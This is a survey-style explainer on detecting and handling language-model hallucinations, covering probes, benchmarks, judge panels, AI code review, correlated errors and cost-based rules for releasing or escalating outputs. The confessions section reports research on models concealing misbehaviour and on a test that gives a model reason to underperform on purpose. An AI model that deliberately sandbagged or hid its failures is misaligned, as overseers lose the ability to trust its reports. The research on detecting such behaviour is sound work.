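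The system reduced hallucinations in Gemma-3-12B, a small Google model, by 58% when it used the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Of those 58 percentage points, 35 came from leaving the corrections in the text while the model kept writing, which reduced later errors. Another 13 came from fixing the flagged claims themselves, and 10 came from training that made the model less likely to hallucinate.

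Changing the activations directly seems to work less well. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that probes could detect hallucinations, but steering the model with the same signal did not correct them.

A probe can run on a different model from the one that wrote the answer. Obeso and colleagues found that probes on one model could judge another model's text with an AUROC typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), a separate open-weight model reads an answer along with the documents it should rely on, and a probe reads that model's activations. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.89 on RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which annotators marked claims that the source documents don't support. People who use closed models can therefore use probes too, but they have to run a second model.

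But false alarms become a problem again when errors are rarer. The F1 score, which combines precision and catch rate, was 0.76 overall at the standard threshold but only 0.40 on answers from the two models that hallucinated about 10% of the time.

### How the signals compare

Different teams test on different models and questions, so their scores are hard to compare. OpenHalDet runs 16 detectors on the same answers from 17 datasets. The table shows the AUROC of six of these detectors on Llama-3.1-8B.

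| | Question answering | Summaries | Maths | Tool use | Average of all 17 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| SelfCheckGPT (contradiction) | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| SAPLMA (a probe) | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.78 |

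Li and colleagues mainly found that a detector's performance depends on both the task and the model. On tool use, self-evaluation had an AUROC of 0.63 with Llama-3.1-8B and 0.79 with Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size from Alibaba. On answers based on retrieved documents, it did better with Llama (0.73) than with Qwen (0.57). For code, a different detector came first on three of the four models. On summaries, no detector reached 0.70 with any of the four models.

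Access to a model's internals also didn't guarantee a better result. On Llama-3.2-3B, the probe MIND averaged 0.75, while CCS, another method that reads activations, averaged 0.57. Asking the model for its confidence scored higher than CCS.

The best probes still have the highest scores in most columns, but they had the advantage of training on 60% of each dataset before being tested on another 20% of it. Perplexity and the sampling methods had no training. An operator whose users ask new kinds of questions won't have labelled examples of them to train on. Performance can then fall sharply, as it did for the agent monitors whose AUROC dropped to 0.527, close to chance, on a new deployment.

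Other studies found semantic entropy much stronger than these low scores suggest. On trivia questions from the same dataset, with the same Llama-3.1-8B model, Obeso and colleagues measured 0.91 and Li and colleagues 0.71. Li and colleagues used only five samples, and they grouped answers with a different program from the one used in some earlier versions of the method. In maths, the samples include the working, so two solutions with the same final answer may not imply each other because their steps differ. That would put correct answers in separate groups, which may be why the maths score is close to chance.

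*PARALLAX* (2026) reports near-chance results on RAGTruth for methods that need extra runs of the model, but the contradiction version of SelfCheckGPT scored between 0.61 and 0.71 on the RAGTruth part of OpenHalDet.

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, an October 2026 study of hallucination benchmarks, argue that a score describes a detector and a benchmark together. They classify benchmarks by three choices:

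- where the errors come from, since a model may have made them naturally or researchers may have planted them;
- which kinds of error the labels distinguish, for example whether a true statement counts as a hallucination when the source document doesn't support it;
- the unit that gets a label, which may be a whole answer, a claim, or a stretch of text.

The unit of text that the reference marks can greatly change a result. In one illustration, the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00 depending on whether the reference marks characters, words, entities or sentences, each scored with its usual metric.

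They also measured how much people disagree about where an error begins and ends. For 154 answers, they treated one annotator's markings as the prediction and combined the others' markings into a reference. When the reference included only characters that most of the others had marked, the average score for exact matches was 0.29. When it included everything that any of them had marked, that score dropped to 0.07, while the score on a measure that accepts any marking inside the reference rose from 0.41 to 0.75.

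An operator choosing a detector therefore can't learn much from a published AUROC alone. It is safer to test the candidates on a few hundred of the system's own outputs, labelled at the level where the safeguard will act, such as the word or the whole answer. If the system can only release or hold a whole answer, a detector's ability to find the exact wrong word hardly matters.

### Why confident errors escape

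Token probabilities, stated confidence and repeated samples all measure how strongly a model favors an answer, but a model can strongly favor a false one. If its training data repeated a wrong opening date for a museum, it may give that date every time, with high probability and high stated confidence, and none of the three signals will reveal the error.

Uncertainty-based detectors fail on hallucinations that the model produces with high confidence, according to work by Simhi and colleagues cited in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026). The title of the Simhi paper adds that models can produce these hallucinations "despite knowing the answer", so missing knowledge isn't the only cause.

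The way developers score a model can also stop it from saying "I don't know", the plainest sign of doubt. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors.

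One error in a long answer can make the next look certain. Suppose a model has little information about a scientist's birthplace and wrongly writes "Lyon". It could easily have written another city, so the uncertainty is visible at that point. But because "studied at the University of Lyon" follows naturally from "Lyon", the model may give those words a high probability even though they are also false.

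*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured semantic entropy in four Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and their reasoning mode switched off. The models wrote long answers, and Claude checked each claim by searching the web. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that came straight after another false claim than on the first false claim in a run. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it fell from 0.255 to 0.167 nats. There were 10,900 of these follow-on claims and 2,858 first ones.

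Next-token entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token, faded even faster. It jumped when the model began a false claim, then halved within one token. The gap between the model's probabilities and those of a larger model took three to five tokens to shrink by half. Chakrabarti concludes that a detector needs an outside reference to catch these errors, because the model's own probabilities no longer reveal them.

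The comparison covers only false claims, but true claims may also be easier to predict in the middle of an answer. Without the semantic entropy of the true claims around the false ones, we can't tell how many more false claims a check would miss. The four models are also small by current standards, and models that reason before answering may behave differently.

The paper's title could also mislead, because larger models still made fewer false claims overall. On one set of questions, the share of supported claims rose from 37% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 75% for one with 32 billion parameters. But between the start and end of an answer, the error rate generally rose by a larger proportion in larger models. Among models with up to 8 billion parameters, the increase in risk after a false claim also grew with size. A false claim made the next one 1.08 times as likely to be false in the smallest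 model and 1.71 times as likely in the largest of this group.

A detector can use this pattern by treating text near a likely error as suspect too. Itkin found that in RAGTruth a word has a 90% chance of being part of a hallucination if the previous word was, and only a 0.6% chance otherwise. He trained a small network to read a whole answer in order, using features such as overlap with the source document and how unlikely each word is according to a separate small model. His network needs no access to the model that wrote the answer, and its AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.73 for a simple classifier that judged each word alone. But only about 6% of the words were hallucinated, and the network's F1 at the standard threshold was 0.24, so it would be more useful for ranking passages than for marking individual words.

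Probes could in principle catch some confident errors, because they learn from labels of right and wrong and don't depend on the model's output being spread out. But they may struggle when the model has partial knowledge of a subject. Itkin cites work by Cheang and colleagues in which the activations for true and false statements became indistinguishable in such cases.

### Training a model to report its failures

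Developers can also train a model to review its answer and report what went wrong. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes doing this with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, the system requests a separate report, which OpenAI calls a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties.

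During training, a second model scores the report only for honesty. Admitting a failure never lowers the reward for the original answer, so hiding it earns no extra reward. The operator pays for one extra output per answer, but only the developer can do the training.

In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" after an opening sentence that has 11 words, and its confession admitted that the answer had not met the requirement. (A program that counts words would have caught this error more cheaply. Confessions are more useful for instructions that no simple rule can test.)

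OpenAI gives a false-negative figure of 4.4%, averaged over tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. This is the share of all answers in which the model broke its instructions and failed to confess. The miss rate, which is the share of instruction-breaking answers that the model failed to confess, must be higher unless every answer broke the instructions. It would be about 9% if half of the answers did, and 22% if a fifth did.

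Almost all of the misses came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes the model had not detected. OpenAI finds this reassuring because it means the model rarely concealed anything. But it is a serious limit for catching ordinary errors, since a model that treats a false date as true will not report it.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a newer and somewhat better training run at OpenAI. After behaving badly, the trained model was more likely than the untrained one to name the behaviour as the reason it had failed an instruction, and less likely to say only that it was unsure. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because even the untrained model rarely confessed to something it hadn't done.

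Results got worse on one test, which gives the model a reason to do badly on purpose. In most of the apparent misses, the model admitted to giving incorrect answers but did not say it did so to avoid a high score. An operator who only wants to catch wrong answers could still use that admission as a flag.

Barak and colleagues also gave confessions to a monitor that normally reads the model's reasoning. In many tests, the monitor did worse with the confession than with the reasoning, though in some of those tests the question was whether a hint had influenced the answer, which a confession isn't designed to cover. They note that because a confession has a fixed structure, it can also leave out problems nobody thought to ask about, and these may still be visible in the model's reasoning.

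## Using a second model to check the first

A model that has learned the wrong opening date for a museum may state it confidently every time without flagging an error. A second model may have learned the right date, or it can check the date against the museum's website. It can also check things a simple program can't, such as whether a summary is faithful to a long report. But each check requires at least one more model call, and the second model also makes mistakes.

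### Four designs

Developers use a second model in four main ways.

| Design | What the second model reads | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Support checker | One claim and a source text | Whether the source supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither |
| Judge | The request and the whole answer, sometimes with grading criteria | A grade, or a choice between two answers |
| Critic | The output and its surroundings, such as the rest of a program | A list of faults, usually with locations and reasons |
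| Step or token verifier | A problem and a worked solution | A score for every step or token |

A support checker performs a task called natural language inference. Given the source sentence "The museum opened to the public in 1931" and the claim "The museum opened in 1911", it should return "contradiction". If the source gives only the museum's address, it should return "neutral", and the operator has to decide whether an unsupported claim counts as a mistake. For a long answer, software splits the text into claims, finds a passage for each one and runs the checker on every pair. The checker won't catch an error that also appears in the source.

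A judge needs no source, but its grade depends heavily on which quality it grades. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), judge models graded written answers from 15 models on relevance (how directly the answer addressed the question) and correctness (how well it agreed with an expert's answer). Qwen2.5-72B had the highest average for relevance (0.82) but only 0.34 for correctness, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.76 for relevance and 0.45 for correctness. Across all 15 models, higher relevance tended to go with lower correctness. A judge has no expert answer at runtime, so an operator who relied on the relevance grade instead would have tended to favour the less accurate models.

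Manrique and colleagues also used a judge that returns more than a grade. It split each expert answer into separate ideas, looked for every idea in the model's answer, and classified each cited law as correct, wrong or non-existent. Only about half of the citations were correct. A person can use results like these to decide where to look for mistakes, which they couldn't do with only a grade of 0.45.

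A critic model lists faults in the first model's output, and a person or the first model can act on each one. An empty list is ambiguous, because the output may be sound or the critic may have missed a fault.

Step verifiers, also called process reward models, score each step of a solution. They show where the reasoning first went wrong, so a system can restart from that point. They work only if software can divide the text into steps, which is easy for a numbered proof and hard for prose. A verifier that scores every token doesn't need this division.

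### A small detector for wrong tokens

Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained such verifiers from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Four existing models checked solutions to maths problems and marked fragments as wrong. The researchers combined these markings into a score for each token, then trained the small models to predict it. The resulting detector takes the problem and solution as input and scores every token in the solution without generating text, so it needs far less compute than a model that reasons about the solution first.

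For the tests, GPT-5 and o3 marked the errors in new solutions. The table gives the range of results over four sets of maths problems.

| | F1 on solutions with errors | Tokens wrongly marked in correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, untrained | 0.06–0.10 | 0–4% |
| Trained detector, 0.6B | 0.61–0.65 | 5–11% |
| Trained detector, 8B | 0.64–0.69 | 1–4% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.51–0.56 | 0–1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.47–0.56 | 0–3% |
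| o4-mini | 0.68–0.76 | under 1% |

The 0.6B detector found errors better than GPT-4.1 and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model about 50 times its size, but not as well as o4-mini. It also marked many more tokens in correct solutions. At a rate of 5%, a correct solution of 400 tokens would have 20 false marks, so an operator who flagged any answer with a marked token would flag nearly everything. The 8B version is a better choice if false alarms matter. Min and colleagues report that the trained detectors also beat all four labelling models on AUROC, so their advantage doesn't come only from a lower threshold.

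The reference labels also came from models. Human raters gave the labels an average of 4.63 out of 5 for quality. However, OpenAI made two of the four models that supplied the training labels and both models that supplied the test labels, so part of the detector's score may reflect a shared style of labeling.

The detector was trained on maths and did worse on programming. The 8B version had an F1 of 0.65 on one set of maths problems. On two sets of programming problems, it scored 0.49 and 0.41 when GPT-4o-mini had written the code, and 0.22 and 0.28 when Gemini 2.0 Flash had written it. Adding code from both models to the training data raised all four programming scores to between 0.57 and 0.74. As with probes, an operator needs training examples that resemble the system's real outputs.

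### AI code review

Software developers already use critics at large scale. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues review before it becomes part of the program. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, now have a model review nearly all of their own pull requests, and both sell the service.

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's code reviewer. When GPT-5 saw only the changed lines, it found many serious bugs but also raised many false alarms. Giving it the whole code base and letting it run code improved its catch rate and precision, and training it specifically for review improved the results further.

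OpenAI deliberately gave up some of the catch rate for higher precision, because developers stop using a tool that is slow or noisy, and a reviewer that nobody reads catches nothing. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as

*P*(correct) × saving − cost of checking − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose missing a real bug would waste 60 minutes later, reading and checking the comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm does another 20 minutes' worth of harm through wasted work and lost trust. The comment is worth posting if it has more than a 37.5% chance of being right. If the fault is a typo that would waste only five minutes, the comment isn't worth posting even when it is certainly right, because checking it takes longer than that.

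While OpenAI is training a model to write code, however, automated graders are meant to catch as many mistakes as possible. Extra false alarms are acceptable because no developer has to read them.

At OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of those comments, 46% led to a change, compared with 53% of comments on human-written code. More than 80% of users' reactions to the comments were positive.

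Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a reviewer in which several agents search for bugs in parallel, then check the candidates to remove false alarms and rank the rest by severity. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. According to Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation, the agents read the change in the context of the full code base, and their findings neither approve nor block it. The share of the company's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect.

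These figures measure how people responded to the comments, so they don't show that Anthropic's reviewer is right 99% of the time and OpenAI's only half the time. An author may ignore a correct comment because the bug is trivial, or change the code to satisfy a wrong one. Marking a finding as incorrect also takes effort, and many people don't bother. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied 54,713 comments by AI reviewers in public Python projects and found that only about 7% of the unresolved ones had received any reply. If Anthropic's engineers also tend to ignore incorrect findings without marking them, the true share of incorrect findings is higher than 1%.

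Developers in that study marked 73% of comments from GitHub's Copilot as resolved, 67% from Cursor and 55% from Codex. Anyone on the project can mark a comment as resolved without fixing anything, so this is also a loose measure. The researchers read 470 discussions of unresolved comments. In 114 of them the developer had accepted the comment, in 112 the developer explained that the code was meant to work that way, and in 67 the comment was wrong. A reviewer with access to the whole code base can still lack information about why the developers wrote it that way.

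Other evidence on the benefits is less favourable. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) covers 3,109 pull requests. Developers merged 45% of those reviewed only by AI agents and 68% of those reviewed only by people. The paper attributes the lower rate to noisy AI comments, but maintainers may also choose to review the changes they expect to merge, which would produce the same gap.

False alarms can do more damage when the code's author is an AI agent. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) gave two Claude models pull requests that broke known design rules. Feedback that identified the violations significantly changed how often the models repaired them, but a general review by Copilot did not. On five pull requests with no violations, each model still edited the code in 12 of 15 runs after reading Copilot's comments, many of which a human author might have ignored.

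All these numbers measure the comments a reviewer made, so they are of little use for estimating how many bugs it missed. The closest figure to a catch rate comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company ran its reviewer on past code changes and found it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Those bugs had already got past the company's engineers and tests, so they were probably harder to find than most. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

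### Why models miss the same errors

The same underlying model writes and reviews code at OpenAI. If it misunderstands a library when writing code, it may repeat the mistake when reviewing and leave no comment. The 46% and 53% figures include only errors the reviewer noticed, so they don't measure how often this happens.

Using another company's model as the checker helps less than one might expect, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the other, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, such pairs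 agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did models that were more accurate, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from faulty answer keys, since two good models will both give the correct answer and be marked wrong. A plausible wrong option could also mislead many models at once.

Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers to grade those of other models. The judge model overrated weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It also underrated stronger models because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

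A panel of judges is a common response to the weaknesses of a single one. If the judges' errors were independent, a majority vote of nine would be much more reliable than one judge. To see what correlation does, suppose that there are *n* judges, each with the same error variance, and that ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two. The variance of their average error is (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n* times that of one judge, while independent judges would bring it down to 1/*n*. The panel therefore averages out error only as well as this number of independent judges:

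effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.4 are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.4) = 9 / 4.2, or about 2.1 independent votes. Five judges are worth about 1.9 and a hundred are worth about 2.5. The total can't exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, however many judges the operator adds.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this correlation for nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models did the support checker's task on 1,000 pairs of sentences, and the majority label of 100 human annotators served as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

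The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best judge alone. The predicted accuracy for independent judges was 94%. The panel did worse than the best judge by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points on two similar datasets and a test of choosing the better of two answers. Asking the judges to reason before answering increased the correlation to 0.46.

The dataset somewhat exaggerates the errors, because Kohli chose many sentence pairs on which people disagree and some of the "wrong" verdicts are defensible. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes. By the same formula, ten human annotators were worth four to six votes, depending on the dataset.

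Even when all nine judges gave the same verdict, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. Flagging every pair on which the judges disagreed would have caught about 90% of the panel's wrong verdicts, but it would also have flagged about 60% of the correct ones, which is far too many for most uses.

The Colombian law benchmark gives a similar result with newer models. On its 305 multiple-choice questions, a majority vote of 15 models scored 0.843, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 0.905. Models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

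The vote fell short partly because the panel included weak models, two of which scored below 0.6. The average model scored 0.75, so voting was still better than picking a model at random. It can be a reasonable choice for an operator who doesn't know which model is best, though a few hundred labelled cases would usually be enough to find out.

Manrique and colleagues also conclude that the group "knows" nearly every answer, because at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. This overstates what the models know, since 15 independent random guesses on a four-option question would include the right answer 98.7% of the time.

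### Whether variety, evidence and tools help

One reply to these findings is that the panels were badly designed. Their members were all language models with similar training, and they had nothing to consult. A better design would use more varied models and give them documents and tools.

Choosing models from different companies makes only a small difference. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was 0.44 for pairs from the same company and 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.60. A panel with only the best model from each company was worth 1.9 votes, slightly less than the full panel.

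Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found the same limit inside the networks of 15 open-weight models from five families, where they trained probes to tell true claims from false ones. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

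The gain is small because shared errors also depend on how often each model is wrong. Across pairs of models, the share of false claims that both accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%. An operator choosing a second model should therefore give more weight to its accuracy on the task than to which company made it. More accurate models tend to err on the same cases, but they are still the better choice if they make far fewer errors in total.

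Giving better judges more weight has had mixed results. It added 0.2 points to the accuracy of Kohli's panel. But when Min and colleagues learned a weight for each of their four labelling models, the F1 of the combined labels rose from 0.60 to 0.78. Most of that gain seems to come from reducing the influence of poor labellers, because a weighted combination of the best two did as well as all four.

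Giving the reviewing model evidence and tools has better support. OpenAI's reviewer improved when it could read the code base and run code. But a model may trust a tool's report without checking it. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested this with a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Eleven model configurations looked for security flaws in C and C++ functions, each with a vulnerable and a repaired version. The models also received notes from the analyser, some of which the researchers had made false.

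If a function copies a user's text into a fixed-size space in memory without first checking the text's length, a note saying that it does check would be a false assurance. Once the function is repaired, a note saying that the check is missing would be a false alarm.

False assurances reduced detection of real flaws by 11 percentage points for one model and by 13 to 19 points for four of the seven models in a follow-up test. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. When a note claimed that a check was missing, the models tended to look for it and find it, but they accepted assurances far more readily. True notes raised accuracy by only about two points.

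A checklist can have a similar effect. In a preliminary test on 30 pairs of functions, one model judged both versions correctly for ten pairs when given only the code. When it had to work through a list of the analyser's points, that number fell to five or six, because it declared more functions safe after finishing the list.

Telling the models to treat assurances as unproven seemed to help at first, but the improvement disappeared on new data. A separate check worked better. The model first compared each note with the code in its own call, and the final call then showed which notes the code contradicted. With false assurances present, this raised one model's accuracy by 12 points on 300 new pairs. A second model gained about half as much, but that gain was not statistically significant.

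Liu and Gao invented the false notes, so their results don't show how often real analysers mislead a model. The models also couldn't run anything themselves. A reviewer that runs the code and sees it crash has strong evidence of a bug, but a passing test is another assurance that it may rely on too much. Extra checking should therefore go to reports that everything is fine, since models already check alarms closely.

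### Estimating shared error without answers

An operator who relies on two models agreeing wants to know how often both are wrong. Measuring that directly requires labelled cases, which are scarce at runtime. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to partly answer the question without labels.

One method uses pairs of claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "The museum opened before 1920" and "The museum opened in 1920 or later". Each model judges the two claims separately. A model that accepts both has accepted a false claim. If both models accept both claims, they have made the same mistake, even though nobody knows which claim is false. The share of pairs on which this happens is the minimum rate at which the models share errors.

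Suppose two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim. The method gives a shared error rate of at least 6%, while the real rate is 10%.

The method can't count the other four cases, in which at least one model was consistent. If the museum opened in 1931 but both models have learned 1911, each will accept "before 1920" and reject "1920 or later". They would give the same answers if the museum really had opened in 1911, so no analysis of the answers alone can distinguish the two situations. The method can therefore never show that shared errors are rare.

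When a typical pair of models both accepted a claim, both were wrong in 8% to 37% of cases across three datasets. The method could guarantee a minimum of only 2% to 11%. It is least informative for the models an operator would most want to use, those that rarely contradict themselves, because the minimum it gives for them is near zero however many errors they share.

The guarantee also depends on well-made pairs. If a program generates a pair in which both claims are true, two models that correctly accept both will be counted as sharing an error. The tests used fixed claims with the models' reasoning turned off, so the rates could differ when one model checks another's long answer.

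The minimum applies to the whole set of claims and doesn't identify which of the claims the models agreed on are wrong. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on labelled examples and the models' activations to rank those claims for review. Its AUROC was 0.82 on the kind of data it had trained on, but about 0.65 on new datasets. Ordinary probes trained to separate true claims from false ones ranked the same claims better, with an AUROC of 0.90 on familiar data, so the operator doesn't need a special detector for shared errors. Both methods need labelled examples, which should include cases where the two models agreed.

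## Deciding when to release, block or escalate

After a check returns a score or a verdict, the safeguard has to release the output, block it or escalate it for review. A 5% chance of error could justify any of the three, depending on how harmful an error would be, how much time and effort a review takes and how likely the reviewer is to notice the error.

### Chow's rule

Engineers faced this problem when they built machines to read printed and handwritten characters. If a machine reads a blurred 7 as a 1, a wrong number enters the records and probably nobody notices. The machine can instead reject the character and leave it for a second scan or for a person to read. In 1957, C. K. Chow derived the best rule for deciding when to reject. His 1970 paper *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (reprinted in Agrawala, 1977, *Machine Recognition of Patterns*) calculates how many rejections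 it takes to avoid an error.

For each image, the machine computes the probability of every possible character. It accepts the most probable one if that probability is at least 1 − *t*, and otherwise rejects the image. If a correct reading costs nothing, *t* is the cost of a reject divided by the cost of an error. If a reject costs 1 cent and an error costs 20 cents, *t* is 5%, so the machine accepts only readings that are at least 95% probable. No other rule gives fewer rejects for the same error rate.

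Chow also showed that *t* is the number of errors removed per extra reject when the machine is made slightly stricter. Removing one error takes about four extra rejects at a threshold of 25% and about a hundred at 1%, so each further error takes more rejects to remove as the machine gets stricter.

The rule assumes that the machine's probabilities are right. If they are, an operator can calculate the error rate from the number of rejects at each threshold, without checking any readings. Chow suggested comparing the calculated error rates with measured ones, since a gap between them shows that the assumptions behind the machine are wrong.

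### What a review is worth

Chow's rule gives every reject the same penalty, which makes sense if the reviewer is always right. Reviewers of AI outputs often miss errors, so the formula also needs a term for how often they catch them. Let *p* be the chance that an output is wrong, *L* the loss if a wrong output is released, *c* the cost of a review, and *r* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches.

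Releasing the output costs *pL* on average. Escalating it costs *c* for the review, plus *p*(1 − *r*)*L* for errors the reviewer misses. Escalation is cheaper when

*c* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L* < *pL*,

which simplifies to

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*.

The threshold for *p* is therefore *c*/(*rL*). Suppose an error costs $200 and a review costs $5:

| Reviewer catches | Escalate if the chance of error is above |
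|---|---|
| Every error | 2.5% |
| Half of the errors | 5% |
| A fifth of the errors | 12.5% |

Weak reviewers catch fewer errors, so each review is worth less and fewer cases justify one. The size of the loss matters just as much as the reviewer's catch rate. For a $2,000 error and a reviewer who catches half of errors, the threshold for review falls to a 0.5% chance of error.

If the reviewer is perfect, the formula reduces to Chow's rule. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives the same result for language models, expressed as a minimum confidence of 1 − *c*/*L*, which is 97.5% in this example.

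The formula assumes that reviewers never change correct outputs into wrong ones. If they do this to a share *s* of correct outputs, at the same loss *L*, the threshold becomes (*c*/*L* + *s*)/(*r* + *s*). For a reviewer who catches half of the errors and makes 2% of the correct outputs wrong, the threshold rises from 5% to 8.7%.

Some reviewers redo the task instead of looking for errors. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a junior agent can hand its task to a senior agent that is right with probability *q*, regardless of what the junior has done. Escalation is then worthwhile when *p* is above 1 − *q* + *c*/*L*. If the senior is right 95% of the time and the costs are the same as before, the threshold is 7.5%. If the junior still has $3 of work to do, escalating also saves that $3, and the threshold falls to 6%.

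Suppose blocking an answer costs $20 because the customer has to phone instead. With a reviewer who catches half of the errors, escalation costs $5 + $100*p* on average, which reaches $20 when *p* is 15%. The cheapest policy is to release outputs with a chance of error below 5%, escalate those between 5% and 15%, and block the rest. With a perfect reviewer, escalation always costs $5, so it is always cheaper than blocking when a reviewer is available.

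### When the score is not a probability

These formulas need a calibrated score, meaning that about 5% of outputs with a 5% score are wrong. Few of the uncertainty signals described earlier meet this standard without adjustment. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) reports average confidence of 74% to 97% in tests of six open-weight models, while actual error ranged from 3% to 80% depending on the task.

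Suppose a model reports 98% confidence in each of a group of answers, but only 94% of them are right. With a perfect reviewer, the confidence required for release without review is 97.5%, so the system releases them all. The expected loss is then $12 per answer, which a $5 review would have avoided.

The probability doesn't have to be accurate everywhere, though. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold a case falls on. If the required confidence is 80%, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88% or 96%.

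An operator can also skip the probabilities and choose the threshold by trial, as long as the score ranks risky outputs above safe ones. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) does this for content moderation, where a model decides whether posts break a platform's rules. The method picks the threshold that minimises the total cost of reviews and missed errors on labelled cases not used in training. The cost of reviews is the reviewers' time multiplied by their hourly pay.

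A single threshold can still be a poor choice if the score is more reliable for some kinds of output than for others. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer the best when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For example, an invoice reader that is overconfident only about handwriting could use a higher threshold for handwritten invoices and keep the same threshold for printed ones.

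*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity, where the model can't determine which answer is right, from novelty, where the case is unlike anything in its training data. For a model that reads handwriting, a blurred 7 is ambiguous, while a letter from an alphabet it wasn't trained on is novel. The model may still assign a probability of 99% to one of the characters it was trained on when it is given the unfamiliar letter.

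A separate program can catch some novel inputs by comparing each input with the training data before the model runs. This also saves the computation of running the model on inputs it would handle badly. But Hendrickx and colleagues note that this design usually catches only novel inputs, because the program doesn't use the model's output. An operator may therefore also need an uncertainty score.

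### Risk and coverage

Selective prediction means answering some cases and abstaining on the rest. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines its two basic measures. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk is the average loss on those cases, which is the error rate if every answer is either right or wrong. The check in the opening example released 9,350 of 10,000 outputs, and 40 of those were wrong, so its coverage was 93.5% and its selective risk was about 0.4%.

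Moving the threshold gives other pairs of values, and plotting them all gives the risk-coverage curve. An operator can read the curve in either direction, to find the error rate at a given coverage or the coverage possible at a given error rate. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares two scores for Qwen-7B, a small Alibaba model, on multiple-choice science questions:

| | Average log-probability of the answer | Model's verdict on its own answer |
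|---|---|---|
| Error rate when answering 80% of questions | 36.9% | 27.1% |
| Share of questions it can answer at a 10% error rate | 0.9% | 46.3% |

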